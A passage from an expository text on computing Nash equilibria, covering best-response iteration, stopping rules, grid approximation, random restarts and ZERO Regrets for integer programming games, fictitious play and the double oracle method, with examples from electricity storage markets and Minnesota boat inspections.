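If B sells 1 MWh, A prefers to sell 2. B then prefers to sell 2, A responds with 4, and B goes back to 1. Staying idle is never a best response, so the game has no pure equilibrium. In its mixed equilibrium, A sells 2 MWh with probability 2/3 and B sells 1 MWh with probability 2/3. If B, like A, had no operating costs, it would always sell 2, and (4, 2) would be a pure equilibrium.

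### When the program should stop

The algorithm printed in the study first computes each operator's best response to idle rivals. The operators then update in turn, and the program stores the profile at the end of each round. It stops as soon as a profile matches any stored one and reports that profile as a Nash equilibrium.

In the example, both operators first sell as much as they can, which gives (4, 2). The next three rounds end at

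(4, 1), (2, 2), (4, 1).

The program finds (4, 1) in its history and returns it as an equilibrium, but the repetition comes from a cycle. At (4, 1), A earns €48 and would earn €50 by selling 2 MWh instead. The revision's printed algorithm keeps this stopping rule, although its text describes a different test, with numerical tolerances and two passes through the operators.

A test that compares each round only with the previous one would reject (4, 1), because both operators changed their sales in the last round. A tolerance on quantities has no effect if it is smaller than one grid step, and a larger one may stop the program while operators are still changing their sales. A tolerance on profit is easier to interpret, because it limits how much an operator could gain by deviating.

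A sound procedure treats the two kinds of repetition differently and ends with a check of every operator:

1. After each round, compare the profile with the one at the end of the previous round. If no schedule has changed, go to step 3.
2. If the profile matches an older one, report a cycle and restart from another profile or with another order of play. Otherwise, begin another round.
3. Take each operator in turn, hold its rivals' schedules fixed and solve for its most profitable schedule.
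4. Report the largest gain that any operator could make by switching. The profile is a pure equilibrium if this gain is zero.

In step 3, the modeller should subtract the operator's current profit from the mixed-integer solver's upper bound on profit, because the true gain cannot exceed this difference. Solvers often stop when the profit of the best schedule found is within a small percentage of the upper bound. If that schedule earns €40,000 and the solver stops within 1%, a schedule that earns about €400 more could still exist.

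The final check also helps with ties, which are common in storage games. The Danish summer day has 18 consecutive hours of surplus, and an operator can often move its charging between hours with the same low price without changing its profit. The solver may return a different schedule each time even when no operator can gain by switching. The stay-put rule prevents this. If the solver breaks ties unpredictably, an earlier profile may reappear even though the run is not stuck in a cycle.

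Puiu and Hauser (2022), in *A fundamental Game Theoretic model and approximate global Nash Equilibria computation*, claim more cautiously that their method gives a pure equilibrium on their grid "if such a point exists". They model 28 producers in the power market that covered Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, for 2,712 separate hours. An assumption about how producers avoid risk reduces each bid to a single number in a bounded range. To find a best response, the program tries evenly spaced values in this range and clears the whole market for each. In a limited number of runs, starting from the result on a much coarser grid reduced both the number of iterations and the running time.

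Their program compares successive profiles, so a longer cycle doesn't pass its convergence test. It also stops after a maximum number of rounds, but the printed version returns the last profile whether or not the run has converged, so a user needs to record why the program stopped.

### What the Danish runs found

In the first version of the study, the price peaks at about €30 per MWh with one operator and €25 with two. The battery charges in three hours of the winter day with one operator and in eight with two. Unmet demand falls as operators are added, most sharply until there are four to six, and almost disappears with eight. The total battery capacity is the same throughout, so the change comes from how the operators use it. A single operator gains by holding back power to keep the price high, while an operator with many rivals has less influence on the price.

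The seasons differ because of when surpluses occur. Winter alternates between surplus and shortage, which lets the batteries charge and discharge several times. In summer, the long surplus fills them early, and six hours of shortage follow. With eight operators, the winter price stays below €5 for most of the day, while the summer price still reaches €25 in the evening. In the first version's results, more renewable power also goes unused as the number of operators rises, particularly at midday in summer.

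Abate and colleagues compare these outcomes with those of a social planner who schedules all the batteries to maximize total welfare. They conclude that two or three competing operators are enough to come close to the planner's result. They describe simulations with one, two, four, six or eight operators, but none with three, so their conclusion about three is an interpolation.

According to the revision, the results for two operators are sensitive to the starting profile. In the first version, the larger operator has twice the smaller one's capacity and earns 1.6 times as much in summer (€71,361 against €43,376) and 2.5 times as much in winter (€39,381 against €15,951). If another start leads to a different equilibrium, the profits may be divided differently, so a single run cannot show how much of the gap is due to size.

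A multi-start test addresses this by running the iteration from many profiles and in several orders, and applying the final check to each result. The modeller can then report the range of prices and profits across the equilibria found. If random starts reach a given equilibrium 5% of the time, 50 independent starts still have about an 8% chance of missing it. The share of runs that reach an equilibrium measures how easily the algorithm finds it, not how likely real operators are to play it. Even if every run ends in a cycle, the game may still have an equilibrium.

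### Writing the equilibrium conditions into one program

Barroso, Carneiro and colleagues (2006), in *Nash equilibrium in strategic bidding*, also restrict bids to a grid, but they find an equilibrium without iterating. Barroso (2006), in *Estratégias de Ofertas Ótimas sob Incerteza e Cálculos de Equilíbrios de Nash*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the method in full. If each firm has M possible bids, the equilibrium bids must satisfy the following condition for every firm and every one of its M bids:

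the firm's profit from its equilibrium bid ≥ its profit from the other bid, with its rivals' bids unchanged.

Three firms with 32 bids each have 32,768 profiles but only 3 × 32 = 96 such conditions. The program solves for equilibrium bids that satisfy all 96 at once. Each condition depends on the profit from a deviation, so the program also includes a separate set of market-clearing conditions for every deviation.

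These clearing conditions contain products of unknowns, such as a bid multiplied by a plant's output. Barroso removes them with a binary expansion, which writes the bid in binary digits. With 32 possible values,

bid = lowest bid + step × (b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄),

where each digit b is 0 or 1. Multiplying the bid by an output g now requires only products of g and a single digit. If g cannot exceed G, a new variable z equals b × g when

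0 ≤ z ≤ G × b and 0 ≤ g − z ≤ G × (1 − b).

If b is 0, the first condition forces z to be 0, and if b is 1, the second forces z to equal g. The problem then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which a standard solver can handle.

In a case study based on Brazil's power system, three large companies choose how much to offer, and the other producers bid their true costs. The program has 17 binary variables and 14,281 constraints and took 620 seconds to solve. The equilibrium price is 306 reais per MWh, compared with 249 if everyone offers their full capacity at cost. The largest of the three companies, Furnas, cuts its output from 7,807 to 6,290 MWh.

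The method searches for multiple equilibria more systematically than restarting an iteration does. Barroso tells the solver to find the equilibrium with the highest price, then adds a condition that the price must be lower and solves again, until no solution remains. This finds equilibria with different prices but can miss some that share the same price. If the first program has no solution, the game has no pure equilibrium on the grid. Best-response iteration cannot prove this, even if it cycles from every starting point the modeller tries. The thesis describes earlier procedures that take cycling as a sign of multiple equilibria, but the iteration also cycles in the game between A and B, which has no pure equilibrium.

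The model *linearne*, in the library of the GAMS optimization software, contains a later program of the same type by Hesamzadeh. The program searches for all the equilibria of a game with seven companies, each with two generating units, loosely based on the market in New South Wales.

The conditions cover only the bids on the grid. In the Brazilian study, Furnas can offer between 6,239 and 7,807 MWh. The lower limit is its output if the three companies colluded, and the upper limit is its least-cost output. The program does not check whether Furnas could gain by offering an amount outside this range.

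The Danish game is much too large for such a list of conditions. An operator with five levels has about 10²⁵ schedules before battery limits rule any out, and each would need its own condition and its own copy of the market. Best-response iteration needs only one schedule per operator in each round, and the solver finds it without listing all the possible schedules.

### From the grid to continuous quantities

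Real batteries can charge at any power up to their limit, so a modeller also needs to know whether an equilibrium on the grid is close to one of the continuous game. The usual argument, which is about profits, assumes that every continuous strategy lies within a distance δ of some grid strategy, and that moving a player's strategy by that distance changes their payoff by at most L × δ. At a grid equilibrium, no grid strategy earns a player more than their current one, and a continuous strategy earns at most L × δ more than its nearest grid strategy. No player can therefore gain more than L × δ by leaving the grid, which makes the profile an ε-equilibrium of the continuous game with ε = L × δ.

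In the output game with two firms and free production, the actual gain is even smaller. At the grid equilibrium (5, 3), the first firm earns 20 and could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5. With a step of 0.1, the gain at (4.1, 3.9) is 0.0025.

A coarse grid can give a much worse approximation. In Todd's game with 100 firms, the only equilibrium in whole numbers has every firm producing one unit and earning 0.5. If fractions were allowed, any single firm could earn about 250 by halving its output, so the profile would no longer be an equilibrium.

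Similar results exist for more complicated games. In *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022), which covers auctions where bidders have private information, the error shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing for some single-item auctions. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* (2026) uses a result of this kind for games that move randomly between states. With a fine enough grid, an equilibrium of the finite game gives an ε-equilibrium of the original on a chosen set of states. *Lipschitz Continuity and Approximate Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Spirakis, 2015) uses the same limit on how fast payoffs can change to build algorithms for games with continuous strategies.

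The Danish model doesn't meet this condition, because its demand curves have steps. In the game between A and B, suppose B sells 1 MWh and A can sell any amount. A earns €54 by selling 3 MWh at €18 per MWh. If it sells 3.01 MWh, the price drops to €12 and its revenue to about €36. No constant L satisfies the condition across such a jump, so a fine grid alone does not make the error small. Rounding a continuous schedule to the grid may also break the requirement that a battery finish the day close to half full, so Abate and colleagues allow a range of final charge levels.

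A grid can also exclude an equilibrium. The pair (3, 1) would be a pure equilibrium if A could sell 3 MWh, and it remains one when both operators can sell any amount up to their limits, but the original grid allows A only 2 or 4 MWh. The 2022 auction paper notes cases where the continuous auction has a pure symmetric equilibrium and the grid version may have none, and models where only the grid version has an approximate equilibrium. Grids can also add equilibria, even without changing the rules of the game, and *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) warns that finite approximations can mislead for this reason.

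With enough players, a pure ε-equilibrium may exist whatever the grid. *Lipschitz Games* (2011) proves this for games with n players and m strategies each if no player can change another's payoff by more than

ε / √(8n × log(2mn)).

For eight operators with 10²⁵ schedules each, the limit is about ε/62. Guaranteeing a profile where nobody can gain more than €1,000 a day therefore requires that a change in one operator's schedule never alter another's profit by more than about €16. Operators sharing a market with steep price steps are unlikely to meet this condition.

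A modeller can measure the approximation error by repeating the final check on a finer grid. Each operator in turn searches among, say, ten times as many power levels while its rivals keep their schedules. If the best new schedule earns only a few euros more, the original grid was fine enough for that profile. If the gain is large, the equilibrium depends on the grid, and the iteration can continue from the current profile with the finer levels.

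## Minnesota counties inspecting boats: random restarts in very large finite games

The storage game in Denmark had at most eight players. In Minnesota, 84 counties run separate programmes to stop boats from carrying invasive species between lakes, and the effect of one county's inspections depends on where the others inspect. In *Random-Restart Best-Response Dynamics for Large-Scale Integer Programming Games and Their Applications* (2026), Lee, Hildebrand and colleagues model the counties as players in a finite game. They search for a pure equilibrium by running best-response iteration from many random starting profiles.

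### A finite game without a payoff table

Each county chooses which of its lakes get an inspection station, up to the number its budget allows. A boat trip is risky if the lake it leaves has an invasive species that its destination lacks. A station at either lake covers the trip, and a trip that could spread two species counts twice. The data contain estimated boat traffic among 9,182 lakes and 2018 records of four invasive species, including zebra mussels. The counties have 436 stations in total, divided roughly in proportion to their state funding.

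This is an integer programming game, in which each player solves an optimization problem with whole-number variables. Here each lake has a variable that is 1 if it gets a station and 0 otherwise, and a county's variables cannot add up to more than its budget. Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues point out in *Integer Programming Games* (2023) that such constraints describe a player's strategies without listing them.

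A payoff table would have to list every strategy profile. A county with 109 lakes and five stations, close to the Minnesota average, can place its stations in about 117 million ways. Eighty-four such counties together have more than 10⁶⁷⁷ profiles. As with the storage operators, a solver can still find one county's best response without listing every option.

### Why existence is hard to decide

A computer can determine whether a pure equilibrium exists by checking every entry in the game's payoff table. If there is no table, the question can be harder than an NP-complete problem. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. The natural proof that a pure equilibrium exists is the equilibrium itself. But to check it, the computer must establish that no player has a better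 strategy among millions or more, which can itself be a hard optimization problem.

The question therefore has two layers, because it asks whether there exists a profile such that, for every player and every alternative strategy, switching brings no gain. Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly broad classes whose first level includes NP. Dragotto and Scatamacchia (2021), in *The ZERO Regrets Algorithm*, prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is complete for the second level, meaning no problem at that level is harder. This holds even for two-player knapsack games, in which each player picks items up to a weight limit and an item's value to a player depends on who else picks it.

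No method can translate every such question into an ordinary integer program of polynomial size unless the levels of the hierarchy are the same, which most researchers doubt. Lee and colleagues show that the question for the inspection games is no harder than the second level, but they leave open whether it is equally hard.

### Selfish and locally altruistic counties

Lee and colleagues compare two kinds of payoff. A selfish county counts only the covered risky trips that end at its own lakes. A locally altruistic county also counts those that start at its lakes and end elsewhere.

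The locally altruistic game has an exact potential: the number of covered risky trips in the state. When a county moves its stations, coverage can change only for trips that start or end in that county, and the county's payoff includes all of those trips. The state total therefore changes by exactly as much as the county's payoff, so best-response updates must eventually stop if counties move one at a time. The placement with the highest statewide coverage is also a pure equilibrium, because any move that raised a county's payoff would raise the total further.

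An example based on one by Lee and colleagues shows that the selfish game has no such guarantee. Counties A and B each have two lakes and one station. A's lakes have one invasive species and B's have another. Boats travel the loop A1 → B1 → A2 → B2 → A1, with 100 on each leg, so all 400 trips are risky.

Suppose A inspects at A1. This also covers the boats leaving A1 for B1, so B does best to inspect at B2. B's station now covers the boats leaving B2 for A1, so A moves to A2. A's station then covers the boats going to B2, so B moves to B1, and A returns to A1. This loop includes all four ways of using both stations. Leaving a station unused is never a best response, so the game has no pure equilibrium. With locally altruistic payoffs, each county counts all 400 trips. Any choice of one lake in each county covers 300 of them, so all four profiles are pure equilibria.

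Some selfish games have an equilibrium that is easy to find. If each county chooses its best placement as if no other county had any stations, and all the chosen lakes are free of the invasive species, these placements form a pure equilibrium. No risky trip starts at an uninfested lake, so a station there covers no trips that another county counts and gives no other county a reason to change its placement.

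### Restarting from random profiles

The algorithm by Lee and colleagues adds random restarts to best-response iteration:

1. Draw a random starting profile that respects every player's constraints.
2. Draw a random order of the players. In that order, each player who can strictly gain switches to a best response, and the others keep their strategies.
3. If nobody switched during the round, stop and report the profile as a pure equilibrium.
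4. Otherwise, begin another round with a new random order, up to a maximum of R rounds.
5. If the iteration has not stopped after R rounds, abandon it and return to step 1. After a set number of restarts, report that the search found no equilibrium.

A random order of play can lead the iteration out of some cycles, as it did in the games drawn at random, but not out of a trap. Restarting as soon as the iteration enters a trap would save time. However, Vahab Mirrokni and Alexander Skopalik showed in 2009 that recognizing a trap is PSPACE-complete in several classes of compactly described games, which probably makes it even harder than deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists. The limit on rounds avoids the need to recognize a trap.

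Let q be the probability that a single attempt reaches a pure equilibrium within R rounds. Lee and colleagues prove that if q is positive and the number of restarts is unlimited, the algorithm finds a pure equilibrium with probability 1. With n players, the expected number of best-response computations is at most

n × R / q.

The attempts are independent, so the probability that the first r all fail is (1 − q)ʳ, which shrinks to zero as r grows. The average number of attempts is 1/q, and each computes at most nR best responses.

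For q to be positive, a pure equilibrium must exist, and a random start must have some chance of reaching one within R rounds. The second condition always holds if every permitted profile can be drawn, because the algorithm may then start at an equilibrium. Lee and colleagues alternate between two ways of drawing starts. One uses as much of each player's budget as possible, which produces profiles that resemble best responses, and the other can produce any permitted profile. The theorem also assumes that the solver finds exact best responses.

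This guarantee is weak, because drawing profiles at random and testing each one would also find an equilibrium with probability 1. Best responding helps only if it makes q much larger, which it doesn't always do. In another example from Lee and colleagues, two players each select any subset of M items arranged in a circle. Player 1 does best to copy player 2's selection, while player 2 does best to choose the items one place further round the circle than player 1's. The only pure equilibria are for both players to select nothing and for both to select everything. An attempt succeeds only if the player who moves second starts with nothing or everything selected. Otherwise, the selections keep shifting round the circle forever.

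Lee and colleagues give q as 1/2²ᴹ for uniformly random starts, but they overlook the equilibrium where both players select everything and some starts that lead to the other equilibrium. The correct value is 2/2ᴹ, or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 items. With R = 20, the formula then allows for about 21 million best-response computations. It would take only a tenth as many to go through all of player 1's selections, compute player 2's best response to each, and check whether player 1 would respond with the original selection.

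Even with restarts, a failed search does not prove that a game has no pure equilibrium. In one knapsack game with three players and 25 items, only 1 of 200 random starts led to a pure equilibrium. At that rate, ten random starts would all fail about 95% of the time.

### Finding the best equilibrium or proving there is none

ZERO Regrets, the exact method that Dragotto and Scatamacchia developed, can prove that no pure equilibrium exists. If there are several, it finds the one with the highest total payoff. It puts all the players' choices into one integer program and proceeds as follows:

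1. Find the profile with the highest total payoff among those that satisfy the players' constraints and all the conditions added so far.
2. If there is no such profile, stop. The game has no pure equilibrium.
3. Compute each player's best response to the profile. If nobody can gain by switching, stop and report the profile.
4. For each player i who can gain, add a condition based on the best response âᵢ just found, and return to step 1. The condition is

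uᵢ(âᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Barroso's program for the Brazilian power market used the same kind of condition but included every condition from the start, while ZERO Regrets adds one only when a candidate violates it. Every pure equilibrium satisfies all the conditions, so the method never excludes one. Each candidate has the highest total payoff of the remaining profiles, so the first to pass the test in step 3 is the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Each failed candidate violates at least one new condition and cannot return, so in a finite game the method must end.

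A small knapsack game from Dragotto and Scatamacchia shows the method at work. Each of two players has room for one of two items. The payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 takes item 1 | Player 2 takes item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes item 1 | 2, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Player 1 takes item 2 | 1, 4 | 7, 1 |

Two profiles share the highest total, 8. Suppose the solver returns the one where player 1 takes item 1 and player 2 takes item 2. Player 2 could earn 3 instead of 2 by switching to item 1. The resulting condition requires player 2 to earn at least as much as item 1 would bring, which removes both profiles in the right-hand column. The two profiles in the left-hand column each total 5. If the solver returns the lower one, player 1 gains by switching to item 1, and one more condition leaves only the pure equilibrium, where both players take item 1.

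The price of stability is the highest total payoff divided by the total payoff at the best pure equilibrium, which is 8/5 here. Dragotto and Scatamacchia prove that it can be arbitrarily large in knapsack games.

One condition can remove a huge number of profiles. Suppose two players play n prisoner's dilemmas at once. In each one, a player always earns more by defecting, although both would earn more if both cooperated. The only pure equilibrium is to defect in all n games, and it has the lowest total payoff of all 4ⁿ profiles. ZERO Regrets finds it on the second candidate, because the first, full cooperation, produces a condition for each player that only defecting in every game can satisfy. Lee and colleagues wrongly present this as a case where the algorithm must reject every other profile separately.

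ZERO Regrets can also maximize something other than total payoff, such as a measure of fairness, if the solver can express it in linear form. To list several equilibria, the user excludes each one after finding it and continues the search. If there is no pure equilibrium, a variant subtracts ε from the left side of every condition and looks for the smallest ε for which some profile satisfies them all, which makes that profile an ε-equilibrium.

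### Combining the two methods

The integer program in ZERO Regrets becomes harder to solve as players are added, because it includes every player's choices and extra variables for the interactions between them. Dragotto and Scatamacchia tested it on knapsack games with two or three players. Lee and colleagues combine ZERO Regrets with best-response iteration to handle larger games.

While a solver works on the integer program, it finds profiles that satisfy the players' constraints. The combined method checks each one and, if it is not an equilibrium, starts a best-response run from it. If the run finds an equilibrium, the solver can skip any part of the search where the total payoff cannot be higher than at that equilibrium. A run that fails still produces best responses, which the method can turn into additional conditions.

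The solver also keeps an upper limit on the total payoff of the profiles it has not yet ruled out. When this limit falls to the total payoff of the best equilibrium found so far, no better equilibrium exists. If the solver instead rules out every profile, the game has no pure equilibrium.

Lee and colleagues tested the methods on 135 games with 2 to 30 players. Best-response iteration with restarts found a pure equilibrium in 128 of them. The combined method succeeded in the same 128, and Lee and colleagues' own implementation of ZERO Regrets alone succeeded in 33. The combined method and ZERO Regrets each had 30 minutes per game.

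| Type of game (27 of each) | Iteration with restarts | Combined method | ZERO Regrets alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, one species | 27 | 27 | 11 |
| Inspections, several species | 23 | 23 | 3 |
| Knapsack, same positive effect throughout | 27 | 27 | 7 |
| Knapsack, varying positive effects | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| Knapsack, negative effects | 24 | 24 | 7 |

The inspection games in these tests used selfish payoffs. In the knapsack games, an effect is the amount that one player's choice of an item adds to or subtracts from that item's value to another player who also chooses it.

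The high success rate is partly due to how Lee and colleagues chose the games. For the last type, they drew the effects from −20 to 0 to make equilibria more likely. Earlier tests had used −100 to 100, and games drawn from that range often have no pure equilibrium, even with two or three players.

It is still unknown whether the seven unsolved games have pure equilibria, but in each of them the iteration reached a profile that is nearly an equilibrium. In the four inspection games, no county could raise its payoff by more than 0.0004%, a gain so small that an integer-programming solver with ordinary tolerances might not detect it. In the three knapsack games, the largest possible gain was below 0.6%.

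In large games, the combined method usually ran out of time before proving that the best equilibrium it had found was the best overall. In a game with 30 counties, several species and the smallest budget, that equilibrium had a total payoff of about 11.2 million, while the method's upper limit on the total payoff was still 24.2 million. ZERO Regrets alone found no equilibrium in this game but lowered the limit to 13.8 million.

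A good starting profile can matter more than the choice of method. In the game with 30 counties, one species and the largest budget, iteration from a profile with no stations reached an equilibrium with a total of 3.7 million. Lee and colleagues also ran a solver for five minutes to find a placement with high statewide coverage, ignoring the counties' incentives. That placement was already a pure equilibrium, and its total of 4.9 million was slightly higher than that of the best equilibrium the combined method found.

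### The 84 counties

For the selfish game with the Minnesota data, the known conditions did not guarantee a pure equilibrium, but iteration from a profile with no stations reached one after five rounds, in about seven minutes. Starting from a placement with high statewide coverage, iteration reached a slightly better one after seven rounds. The combined method found five pure equilibria in an hour, and ZERO Regrets alone found none.

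The best equilibrium found covers about 761,000 risky trips, compared with 759,000 for the one reached by starting with no stations. Lee and colleagues call it socially optimal in their introduction, but the solver ran out of time with an upper bound of about 862,000, so another pure equilibrium could cover up to 13% more trips.

A central planner could do better than any equilibrium found so far. The best placement the solver found when it ignored the counties' incentives covers about 888,000 trips, 17% more than the best selfish equilibrium. If all the counties were locally altruistic, best responding from this placement could only raise coverage and would end at a pure equilibrium at least as good. Changing what the counties care about could therefore improve coverage far more than choosing among the known selfish equilibria.

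Higher total coverage does not benefit every county by the selfish measure. Moving from the best selfish equilibrium to the planner's placement raises Otter Tail County's covered incoming trips from 47,863 to 58,200 but lowers Winona County's from 1,579 to 1,444. Selfish payoffs add up to statewide coverage because each trip ends in exactly one county. Locally altruistic payoffs count a trip between two counties twice, so the equilibrium with the highest total payoff need not be the one that covers the most trips.

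## Collecting best responses to reach a mixed equilibrium

Restarting or changing the order of play cannot help if a game has no pure equilibrium, as in the pay-as-bid auction between the two power plants. The modeller can instead record past strategies and use them to look for a mixed equilibrium. The players can respond to the average of past play, or the modeller can solve a smaller game that contains only the recorded strategies.

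### Responding to the average of past play

George Brown proposed the averaging method, now known as fictitious play, in 1949 to solve two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past strategies as a mixed strategy and chooses a pure best response to it.

Suppose the players of matching pennies move in turn, each best responding to the other's past choices and repeating their own last choice when both options are equally good. If the first player starts with heads, they play heads once, tails 4 times, heads 8 times, tails 12 times and so on. Play never settles, but each run is at most four rounds longer than the one before, so a single run makes up a shrinking share of the history. The first player's share of heads approaches the 50% of the game's only equilibrium. It is 36% after 25 rounds, 52.2% after 1,013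 and 50.7% after 9,941.

Whenever the shares converge in a finite game, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. If a strategy did worse than another against the limiting shares, the player would eventually stop choosing it, and its share would fall to zero.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that Brown's method solves every finite two-player zero-sum game. A zero-sum game has a value v, the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. After t rounds, let V be the most that player 1 could have earned in total by using one strategy throughout, given what player 2 did. Let U be the least that player 2 could have paid in total by using one strategy throughout, given what player 1 did. Then

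U/t ≤ v ≤ V/t,

because player 1's past shares guarantee U/t and player 2's past shares hold player 1 to V/t. In the run above, these limits are −0.28 and 0.04 after 25 rounds, and −0.044 and 0.001 after 1,013. The value is 0.

Robinson shows that the gap V − U grows more slowly than t. She argues by induction on the size of the game, assuming that the result holds for every game formed by deleting some strategies. For any small ε, there is then a number T such that T rounds of fictitious play in any of these smaller games produce a gap of less than ½εT. She then divides the history of the full game into blocks of T rounds.

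- If some strategy is never a best response during a block, the players act as if it did not exist. The block is then a stretch of play in a smaller game, and it adds less than ½εT to the gap.
- If every strategy is a best response at some moment during a block, each one was level with the leader at that moment. No strategy's total can change by more than a per round, where a is the largest payoff in absolute terms. At the end of the block, each player's totals therefore lie within 2aT of one another, and Robinson deduces that the gap is at most 4aT.

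Counting from the last block of the second kind shows that the gap after t rounds is at most 4aT + ½εt. This is below εt once t exceeds 8aT/ε, so the two limits on the value meet. If there is no such block, a similar count from the start gives the same conclusion.

The proof covers players who move in turn and players who move simultaneously. Robinson observed that taking turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that modern textbooks describe the simultaneous form, although Brown's players updated in turn. Berger gives a simple proof that play in Brown's order converges in nondegenerate games with an ordinal potential.

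Convergence can be very slow. In matching pennies, the error after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at this rate in zero-sum games. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved this with a game in which each player picks one of n strategies and player 1 wins 1 if the choices match. If ties between best responses are broken unfavourably, the error can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). At that rate, halving the error in a game with ten strategies takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many rounds.

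### Shapley's game

Robinson's theorem does not extend to games in which the players' interests only partly conflict. In 1964, Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gave an example with three strategies for each player. Shapley states only how the players rank the outcomes. With 2 for a player's favourite outcome, 1 for the next and 0 for the worst, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

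| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, each player uses each strategy with probability 1/3. Suppose both players start with their first strategy, update simultaneously, and repeat their last choice if it is tied for best. Fictitious play then proceeds as follows:

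| Rounds | Profile | Length of run | Player 1's shares of rows 1, 2 and 3 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | row 1, column 1 | 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2–4 | row 1, column 3 | 3 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 5–13 | row 3, column 3 | 9 | 31%, 0%, 69% |
| 14–37 | row 3, column 2 | 24 | 11%, 0%, 89% |
| 38–100 | row 2, column 2 | 63 | 4%, 63%, 33% |
| 101–262 | row 2, column 1 | 162 | 2%, 86%, 13% |
| 263–676 | row 1, column 1 | 414 | 62%, 33%, 5% |

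Each run is eventually about 2.5 times as long as the one before it, so the latest run makes up about 60% of the history. The shares keep swinging around the equilibrium without converging to it.

The runs grow so fast because leads here grow faster than they shrink. Row 3's lead over row 2 is how much more it would have earned player 1 if used throughout. While player 2 uses column 3, in rounds 2 to 13, this lead grows by 2 per round, from −1 to 23. After player 2 moves to column 2, the lead shrinks by only 1 per round, so player 1 keeps using row 3 for another 24 rounds. In matching pennies, a lead shrinks as fast as it grows, so the runs get only slightly longer.

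### Keeping a list of strategies

Fictitious play uses the players' past frequencies as its estimate of the equilibrium probabilities. The alternative is to record only which strategies have been best responses and to calculate the probabilities separately:

1. Start a list for each player with at least one strategy.
2. Find an equilibrium, pure or mixed, of the restricted game in which players may use only the strategies on their lists.
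3. For each player, find a best response to the others' equilibrium strategies among all the player's strategies, including those not on the list.
4. If nobody can gain, stop. The equilibrium of the restricted game is also an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise, add the best responses of the players who can gain to their lists and return to step 2.

In the pay-as-bid auction, suppose both plants' lists start with the bid of 10. The method then takes three rounds:

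| Bids on both lists | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Revenue per plant | Best response in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | both bid 10 | 500 | 9, which earns 540 |
| 9, 10 | both bid 9 | 450 | 8, which earns 480 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 8, 9 and 10 with probabilities 21/41, 4/41 and 16/41 | 439 | no bid earns more |

The method stops at the mixed equilibrium from the earlier section after using three of the ten bids. Best-response iteration also goes from 10 to 9 to 8, but then continues to 7 and returns to 10.

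The result of the third round depends on the solver, because the game with bids 8, 9 and 10 also has a pure equilibrium in which both plants bid 8. Each then earns 400, and neither can do better with 9 or 10. A plant could earn 420 by bidding 7, so if the solver returns this equilibrium, the method adds 7 to both lists. The method then stops after solving the game with bids 7 to 10, because any equilibrium of that game is also an equilibrium of the whole auction. A bid of 6 or less earns at most 360 against these bids, while a bid of 10 always earns at least 400. The only equilibrium of that game in which both plants use the same probabilities is again the mixture above, which never uses 7.

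### Why the method ends

In a finite game, the method always ends at an equilibrium. At an equilibrium of the restricted game, no strategy on a player's list earns more than the player already gets, so any best response in the full game that does earn more is not yet on the list. In every round, the method therefore either stops or adds at least one strategy. There are finitely many strategies to add, and once the lists contain all of them, the restricted game is the full game.

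This limit is much smaller than the one from the counting argument for best-response iteration, which depends on the number of profiles. Ten firms with 101 possible prices each have about 10²⁰ profiles but only 1,010 strategies, so if each firm's list starts with one price, at most 1,000 prices can be added. If each player has millions of strategies or more, as the Minnesota counties do, even this limit gives little assurance that the method will finish quickly.

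If the only equilibrium uses every strategy, the lists must grow to include them all. In Shapley's game, starting from row 1 and column 1, the method adds column 3, row 3, column 2 and row 2. The lists are then complete, and the only equilibrium gives each strategy probability 1/3. The method solves a game in which fictitious play can fail to converge, but it has to solve the full game to do so.

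The lists can also grow long when the equilibrium is simple. Suppose each power plant could supply all 100 MW. Starting from 10, the method adds 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 2, because at each step both plants make the lowest listed bid in the restricted game's equilibrium. It stops with nine of the ten bids on each list, although both plants bid 2 in the final equilibrium. If each list had started with only 2, the method would have stopped at the first test.

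With continuous strategies, the method needs a tolerance ε. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso (2020) prove in *Computing Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games* that it finds an ε-equilibrium in finitely many rounds if the strategy sets are bounded and payoffs change by at most L per unit of distance, the condition used earlier to compare a grid with continuous quantities. Each new strategy must then be more than ε/L away from all the old ones, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many strategies that far apart.

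### Two-player zero-sum games

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the method for two-player zero-sum games in 2003 and called it double oracle. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and the method uses one for each player. The three researchers applied it to planning a robot's route past sensors placed by an opponent. There are far too many routes to list, but a shortest-path algorithm finds the best one quickly.

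Solving the restricted game is easy in this setting because it is a linear program. If aᵢⱼ is player 1's payoff from row i and column j, player 1 chooses probabilities xᵢ that maximize v, subject to

the sum over i of xᵢ × aᵢⱼ ≥ v, for every column j on the list.

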